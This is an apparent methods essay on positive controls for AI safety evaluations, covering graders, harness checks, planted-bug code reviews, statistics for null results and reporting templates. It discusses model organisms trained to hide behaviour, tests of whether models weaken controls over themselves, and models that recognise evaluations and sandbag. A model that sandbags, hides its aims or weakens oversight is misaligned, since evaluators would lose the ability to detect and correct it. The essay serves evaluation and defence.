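If people look for bugs mainly when a result surprises them, a team needs checks that it runs whatever the score. The first three of the six checks below are positive controls. All six may take several days for a new experiment, but much less time when the team repeats it.

### The checks, in order

| When | Check | What it catches | What it misses | Rough cost |
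|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Send a known correct solution through the harness and grader | Graders that reject right answers, broken tools, short time limits | Correct answers in a form nobody thought of | Minutes to run, but up to days of expert work to write a solution |
| Before | Test a model known to have the capability or a planted behaviour | Wrong chat templates, missing tools, adapters that don't load | Faults that affect only the model under test, and sandbagging | One extra run, plus training if the behaviour has to be planted |
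| Before | Attack a system known to be weak | Broken attack code | Attacks that don't suit the defence | Often under an hour |
| During | Record "error" apart from "fail", and stop above a set limit | API failures, timeouts, crashes | Faults that look like ordinary failures | A few lines of code and some interrupted runs |
| After | Read a random sample of failed transcripts | Empty prompts, misgraded answers, agents that gave up early | Transcripts that never reached the collection | About four hours for 23 transcripts |
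| After | Have someone who didn't write the code review it | Shuffled labels, wrong files, definitions that are too narrow | Whatever the reviewer overlooks | Half a day or more |

A known solution tests more if it goes through the whole harness instead of straight to the grader. In this code, a script takes the model's place and sends the solution's commands one at a time, with the same tools and time limits that the model will have:

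```python
for task in tasks:
    assert run(Script(task.solution), task) == "pass"
    assert run(Script(task.wrong_solution), task) == "fail"
    assert run(Script([]), task) != "pass"
```

The last two lines check that a wrong solution and an attempt with no commands don't pass.

The person who wrote the grader should not also write the solutions used to test it, because their solutions will probably be in the form the grader expects. CORE-Bench's reference answers came from its designers' own runs, so the grader would have accepted them even while it rejected agents' answers over rounding. Someone who writes a solution from the task description alone will also notice if the tests require something the description leaves out, as many of SWE-bench's did. If the grader accepts 20 out of 20 such solutions, its sensitivity is at least 86% with 95% confidence, as long as the solutions resemble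 what a model would write.

A script doesn't use a chat template or prompt, so the team also has to run a real model to test those. A model with a known success rate is the most informative choice. If it solved 80% of the tasks in another team's harness but solves only 40% here, weak elicitation or a bug has halved its success rate. The control should use the same code as the real test, with only the model's name or path changed. Otherwise the control may load correctly through one function while the model under test fails to load through another.

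A developer testing its most capable model has no stronger one to use as a control, but it can put a complete solution in the prompt and ask the model to carry it out. If the score is still zero, the model has probably either refused or run into a fault in the harness, and a transcript will usually show which. The developer can then gradually reduce the solution to shorter hints to find where the model starts to fail.

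When the experiment tests a defence, the control is an attack on an undefended system, where success should be close to 100%. This control would have exposed DEEPSEC's weak attacks. It might not have exposed the bug in Sabre's evaluation, which was in the code that handled the defence's transformation. The team should therefore also attack the defended system with a perturbation limit so large that no defence could work.

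During the run, the code should treat an attempt as an error until it has evidence of something else:

```python
def record(task, counts):                     # counts is a Counter
    status = "error"
    try:
        answer = run_attempt(task)
        if answer.complete:
            status = grade(answer, task)      # "pass" or "fail"
    except Exception as problem:
        log.error(problem)
    counts[status] += 1
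    total = sum(counts.values())
    if total >= 20 and counts["error"] / total > 0.05:
        raise SystemExit("too many errors")
```

An attempt counts as a failure only if the grader has read a complete answer, so many unforeseen faults are recorded separately as errors. The last two lines stop the run if, after at least 20 attempts, more than 5% are errors. If 1% of attempts break, the rule has less than a 2% chance of stopping the run at the 20th attempt. If 15% break, the chance is 82%. The team should also count errors separately for each task, since an overall error rate of 2% can mean that one task in fifty never ran.

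The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar precaution in tests of whether a model will weaken a control over itself. The evaluators ran 20 audits in each scenario, or 320 per model. They dropped audits that had an invalid set-up, never reached the decision point or lacked evidence of what happened, as well as those in which the model seemed to recognise the test. This keeps a broken run from counting as good behaviour. But readers need to know how many audits were left, because zero bad actions in 30 audits is much weaker evidence than zero in 300.

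After the run, somebody should read failed transcripts picked at random, not just the first few or the shortest. If the grader has wrongly failed 6 of 60 attempts, reading 23 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, and takes about four hours at ten minutes each. The reader can sort spurious failures from real ones at the same time, as METR did with GPT-4o. Mixing in a few successes from the control run without telling the reader also helps, since someone who overlooks those would overlook the model's successes too.

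### Where positive controls come from

Positive controls are routine in laboratory science, and drug regulators have worked out in detail what a trial without one can show. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a guideline whose text was agreed internationally for Europe, Japan and the United States, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial lacked assay sensitivity.

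To tell these apart, the guideline recommends a trial with three groups. Suppose one group takes a new painkiller, another takes a placebo and the third takes ibuprofen. If ibuprofen beats the placebo and the new drug does not, the new drug is probably ineffective. If ibuprofen does no better than the placebo either, the trial doesn't show whether the new drug works.

The FDA lists depression, anxiety and angina among the conditions for which effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo, even in well-run trials. Past success with the same design therefore isn't enough to show that a new trial could have detected an effect. The researchers must also show that they ran the new trial well, with patients who had the disease and took their medicine. Similarly, an AI evaluation that detected a capability last year may have broken since.

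The closest parallel to a test for dangerous capabilities is a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause some side effect. Under the guideline, such a trial should ordinarily include another drug that does cause it. The guideline also warns that researchers who want to find no difference have less reason to prevent mistakes that could hide one. Researchers who want to prove that a drug works have a strong reason to run a careful trial, because most mistakes make the drug look useless.

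### When people dispute the control

A positive control can itself be in doubt, as happened in a long argument over bisphenol A (BPA). Manufacturers use BPA, which weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen, to make polycarbonate plastic and coatings for food containers. American and European regulators had judged it safe at current exposures, mainly because a few industry-funded studies found no harm at low doses.

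Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) argued in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* that these studies could not have found any effect. Two of the earlier studies included a synthetic oestrogen called DES as a positive control, and it had no effect either. An expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program rejected both as unusable. Another study used CD-SD rats. According to Myers and colleagues, these rats show the relevant effects only at daily doses of at least 50 micrograms of a potent oestrogen per kilogram of body weight, over 100 times the dose a woman gets from the contraceptive pill.

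The director of the rat study answered in Tyl (2009), *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*. The official guidelines don't require a positive control and the study had none, but rats from the same source had responded to oestrogen in other work by the same laboratory. Tyl also questioned the failed DES controls. Vom Saal had recommended the dose, but nobody had replicated the effect that swallowing so little DES was supposed to have. If the effect was not real, its absence didn't show that the studies were insensitive.

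Tyl's later study, in mice, did include an oestrogen, which had clear effects. Myers and colleagues objected that the dose was so high that it only confirmed how insensitive the test was. Tyl replied that earlier work had found some effects at a tenth of that concentration, and that animals need more of a hormone when they take it gradually with their food.

Much of the later evidence favours Tyl on this point. In *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards*, a committee of German toxicologists judged the complaint about insensitive animals invalid. An American government programme then tested BPA alongside a strong oestrogen. The oestrogen had clear effects, but the programme's core studies found no consistent effects from low doses of BPA, according to *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors*. Yet the wider dispute continues.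 *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* reports that the European Food Safety Authority has set a daily limit of 0.2 nanograms per kilogram and sees a health concern, while regulators in North America, Australia and Asia see no significant risk at current exposures, which they put below 500 nanograms.

It follows that a team running an AI experiment should confirm that its control really has the capability or behaviour before relying on it, and should choose a control that is about as hard to detect as the risk in question. A model that schemes openly in every run is too easy to detect, like a hundredfold dose of oestrogen. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, use a mathematical model in which a test's sensitivity can differ for each level of danger. In that model, good sensitivity at low levels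 doesn't help to detect an AI system that has passed a higher one.

### Models with planted behaviour

In safety research, the control is often a model that researchers have trained or instructed to behave badly, known as a model organism. The easiest kind to make needs no training. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) describes a check on AI graders that uses five copies of one model, each with a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The researchers wrote the prompts so that they knew in advance how a sound grader would rank the five copies. They needed a known ranking because graders that share a bias can agree and still measure nothing useful.

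Hidden behaviour is not very convincing when it comes from instructions, so many researchers train it into a model's weights. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of models trained this way for testing auditing tools. Its designers also trained the models, to varying degrees, not to reveal their hidden behaviour when asked directly, because a model that readily reveals it is easy to catch and a poor stand-in for one that conceals its aims.

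*CleanScore* (2026) shows how much a control of this kind can reveal about a test. CleanScore is an audit that looks for signs that a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, such as doing better on the published wording than on fresh versions. To find out whether the audit works, the researchers trained small models on four sets of data:

| Training data | What the audit should find |
|---|---|
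| Unrelated instructions | Nothing |
| Arithmetic practice without any of the benchmark's questions | Nothing |
| The same practice plus exact copies of 60 of the 120 questions | Exposure |
| The same practice plus reworded versions of those 60 | Exposure |

They did this with two families of models, comparing each kind of exposure with arithmetic practice alone. For SmolLM2, the audit clearly detected the exact copies, with a positive difference in nine out of ten training runs. For Qwen2.5, the difference was also positive on average, but not clear enough to count as a detection. The audit did not detect the reworded questions in either family.

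If this audit finds nothing, the model may still have trained on reworded questions, and for a model like Qwen2.5 even exact copies are hard to rule out. A team that had tested only SmolLM2 with exact copies would have greatly overestimated how well the audit works. The models had only 0.36 and 0.5 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

Researchers can also run a positive control after an experiment has found nothing. *SteerCheck* (2026) tests claims about steering, a method of changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. Its researchers added a positive control after an audit with negative results, because "a negative audit is uninterpretable until the gate is shown to be passable". The control passed in two model families. They had fixed its design before seeing its results and did not change the audit's criteria afterwards. Without these precautions,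 a late control is weak evidence, because a team could adjust the test until the control passed.

Planted behaviour may be easier to detect than behaviour that arises by itself. The training that plants it can have side effects, such as a general loss of ability or unnatural reasoning, and a detector may react to those. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares earlier projects and finds that all of them reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but few checked whether the model had otherwise stayed normal. Without that check, a team should treat the sensitivity it measures on a model with planted behaviour as an optimistic estimate.

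A real case can sometimes serve as the control. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found the four incidents the company already knew about, as a working scan should.

### Who should review the code

There seems to be no published study of how well AI reviewers find silent bugs in the code of safety experiments. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary software. In the BOBA study of coding agents, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than guessing when it reviewed work. People may not be much more reliable. Most of the applicants in Ferman and Finamor's experiment missed the planted error, although their task was to analyse data, not to review code.

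A team can measure how well its reviewer finds bugs by planting some. It makes ten copies of the experiment's code and breaks each in one way, for instance by shuffling the labels, loading the wrong adapter or cutting off the last line of every answer. It then gives the reviewer these copies mixed with intact ones. If the reviewer finds seven of the ten bugs, the true detection rate is probably between 35% and 93%. That range is wide, but most teams currently have no estimate. The team also counts how many intact copies the reviewer rejects, because someone has to investigate each false alarm. Running the positive controls on the same ten broken copies shows how many of the bugs the controls catch.

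An AI reviewer is probably more useful when its output is something the team can run. An opinion that the grader "looks correct" is hard to check, but if the reviewer has to write a correct answer that the grader marks wrong, anyone can confirm the bug in seconds. A second person or a different model can also write a new grader from the task description, without seeing the original, and run both on all the saved answers. The two graders will usually disagree on only a few answers, which a person can read.

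Adding another grader won't help if the description is too narrow, as it was for the covert-action detector that missed open objections. A reviewer should also see the raw transcripts and the claim the team wants to make, and ask what behaviour would support that claim but not be counted by the code.

### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose a model makes 60 independent attempts and the grader records no success. If the true success rate is *p*, the grader's sensitivity is *s* and it never passes a failed attempt, the chance of this result is

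(1 − *s* · *p*)^60

The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For a perfect grader, *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the standard formula, 1 − α^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of attempts and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For an imperfect one, the result has to be divided by *s*:

| Sensitivity *s* | Upper bound after 0 of 60 |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 5% |
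| 0.5 | about 10% |
| 0 | none, because such a grader always reports zero |

The formula assumes that each attempt is separate evidence. If the 60 attempts are really 12 tasks with five tries each, a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes the usual correction, which divides the number of attempts by

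1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ

where *m* is the number of tries per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With five tries and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 attempts are worth about 20 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from about 5% to about 14%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly for the final figure.

Kaur also defends null results against critics who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. If a model gave harmful replies to 1% of prompts, it would get through 520 prompts without one only 0.5% of the time, so such a result is good evidence against a rate that high. If the rate were one in 10,000, the same result would happen 95% of the time, so it is very weak evidence against a rate that low. These figures assume that the harness and grader work.

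### A statistical test for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the absence of a capability as something an evaluator has to prove. The evaluator chooses a threshold success rate, runs a number of independent attempts, and uses the number of successes to test whether the true rate is below the threshold. If there are no successes, 59 attempts are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, but a threshold of 1% takes 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were based on too few attempts for the thresholds that their policy claims implied.

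They also cover testing many capabilities at once, which gives more chances for a wrong all-clear. One of their corrections, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and a threshold of 5%, the number of attempts needed for each capability rises from 59 to 104.

Another of their procedures is a sequential test, a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It checks the evidence after every attempt and stops once the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average. The evaluator also picks a lower rate, *p*₁, that would be acceptable, and keeps a running total. Each failure adds ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) to the total, and each success adds ln(*p*₁/*p*₀), which is negative.

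Suppose *p*₀ is 5% and *p*₁ is 1%. The evaluator accepts a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the capability absent, and a 20% chance of failing to declare it absent when the rate is 1%. The evaluator declares the capability absent once the total reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.77. Each failure adds about 0.041 to the total, and each success subtracts about 1.61. The test stops after 68 attempts if none succeed, or after 108 if one does. A test with a fixed number of attempts and the same permitted error rates would need 124.

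This efficiency is dangerous when the equipment is broken. If a harness sends empty prompts, every attempt fails, and the test stops after 68 attempts, the minimum needed to conclude that the capability is absent. Evaluators should therefore confirm that the positive controls pass before starting a sequential test.

The hypothesis is about the model's true success rate, but the evaluator can only test it using the successes that the grader recorded. The conclusion therefore follows only if the harness gives every attempt a fair chance and the grader records every success. If the grader's sensitivity is 0.5, a test against 5% shows only that the true rate is below 10%. To show that the true rate is below 5%, the evaluator has to test against 2.5%, which takes 119 attempts instead of 59. Correcting for testing ten capabilities doesn't solve this problem if all ten tests use the same broken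 grader.

### Why more attempts can't replace a control

Usually nobody knows whether the grader is broken. Bayes' rule shows how much this uncertainty matters. In a made-up example, evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has some capability, and a sound test would miss the capability 5% of the time. If *M* is the chance of a null result from a model that has the capability, and a model without it always produces a null, then the probability that the capability exists after a null is

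0.3 · *M* / (0.3 · *M* + 0.7)

For a sound test, *M* is 0.05 and the result is 2.1%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a bug has silenced the whole experiment. *M* becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145, and the probability nearly triples:

| Situation | *M* | Probability that the capability exists after a null |
|---|---|---|
| The test is certainly sound | 5% | 2.1% |
| 10% chance of a silencing bug | 14.5% | 5.9% |
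| The same, with unlimited attempts | 10% | 4.1% |
| 10% chance of a bug, but the experiment passed a control that catches 90% of such bugs | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| The same control, with unlimited attempts | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Unlimited attempts would reduce the 5% chance of missing the risk through bad luck to zero, but they wouldn't change the 10% chance of a bug. Without a control, no amount of testing can bring the probability that the risk exists below 4.1%. A passed control reduces the chance of a bug to about 1.1%, which makes extra attempts worthwhile again.

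This can determine whether a model is judged safe enough to release. Kaur suggests basing the standard of evidence on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. If it would be 100 times as bad, the developer should release the model only if the probability that it is unsafe is below about 1%. In the example, evaluators could never meet this standard without a control. If they ran a control and it passed, they would meet the standard by making about 50% more attempts, which would reduce the chance of bad luck from 5% to about 1.2%.

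The 10% and the 90% are invented, and a developer would have to estimate both. Planting bugs in copies of the code gives a rough estimate of the 90%. The 10% is harder to estimate, though a team that records the bugs it finds in its own experiments would at least have a minimum. The calculation also assumes that a bug hides either every success or none. A control might still pass with a grader that misses half of all successes. This is a reason to compare the control's score with its known success rate instead of checking only that it is above zero.

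A passed control provides little evidence about sandbagging. Kaur points out that a reference model may perform normally while the model under test recognises the evaluation and holds back. The test would then be less sensitive for the model under test than for the reference model, and the true probability would be higher than calculated.

### What a report of a null result should state

Kaur proposes a template of more than 20 items for reporting that a test found no harm. A shorter list covers the faults described so far. The example is an invented test with 60 hacking tasks and one attempt at each:

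| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Model name returned by the API, file hashes, tools, token and time limits |
| Attempts planned, completed and lost | 60 planned, 60 completed, including 4 rerun after timeouts |
| Successes, in the same unit as the attempts | 0 of 60 |
| Known solutions recognised by the grader | 20 of 20, so sensitivity is at least 86% |
| Result for a model known to have the capability | 31 of 60, against 33 of 60 in another team's harness |
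| Failed transcripts read | 23, picked at random, with no grading errors |
| Code review | By whom, with what access, and how many planted bugs the reviewer found |
| Upper bound on the success rate | 4.9% with a perfect grader, 5.7% at 86% sensitivity |
| Result that would have changed the decision | 3 or more successes, fixed before the run |

The 5.7% figure combines two estimates, each with 95% confidence, so the confidence in both together is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. Finding no errors in the 23 sampled transcripts doesn't lower the figure, because as many as five of the 60 failures could still have been successes.

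It matters whether a report counts harmful responses or the prompts that drew them. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 responses, but the report didn't state how many of those were harmful. A reader can tell how many prompts could draw a harmful response, but not how often a user would get one.

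Developers already have nearly all of this information when they finish an evaluation. But Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total in a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers. Kaur also observes that laboratories routinely build models known to have a capability, but almost never publish how often their tests detect it.

The conclusion should claim no more than the numbers support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are in general "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". In the example, the evaluators could write that the model's success rate on these tasks, with these tools and limits, was probably below 6%, but not that the model is unable to hack.

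Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as the tasks in a biological weapons test or their solutions, but a developer can usually publish the counts, the control results and the upper bound safely. For the details it withholds, the developer can give an outside reviewer confidential access to the code and transcripts, and state in the report who the reviewer was and what they were not allowed to see.
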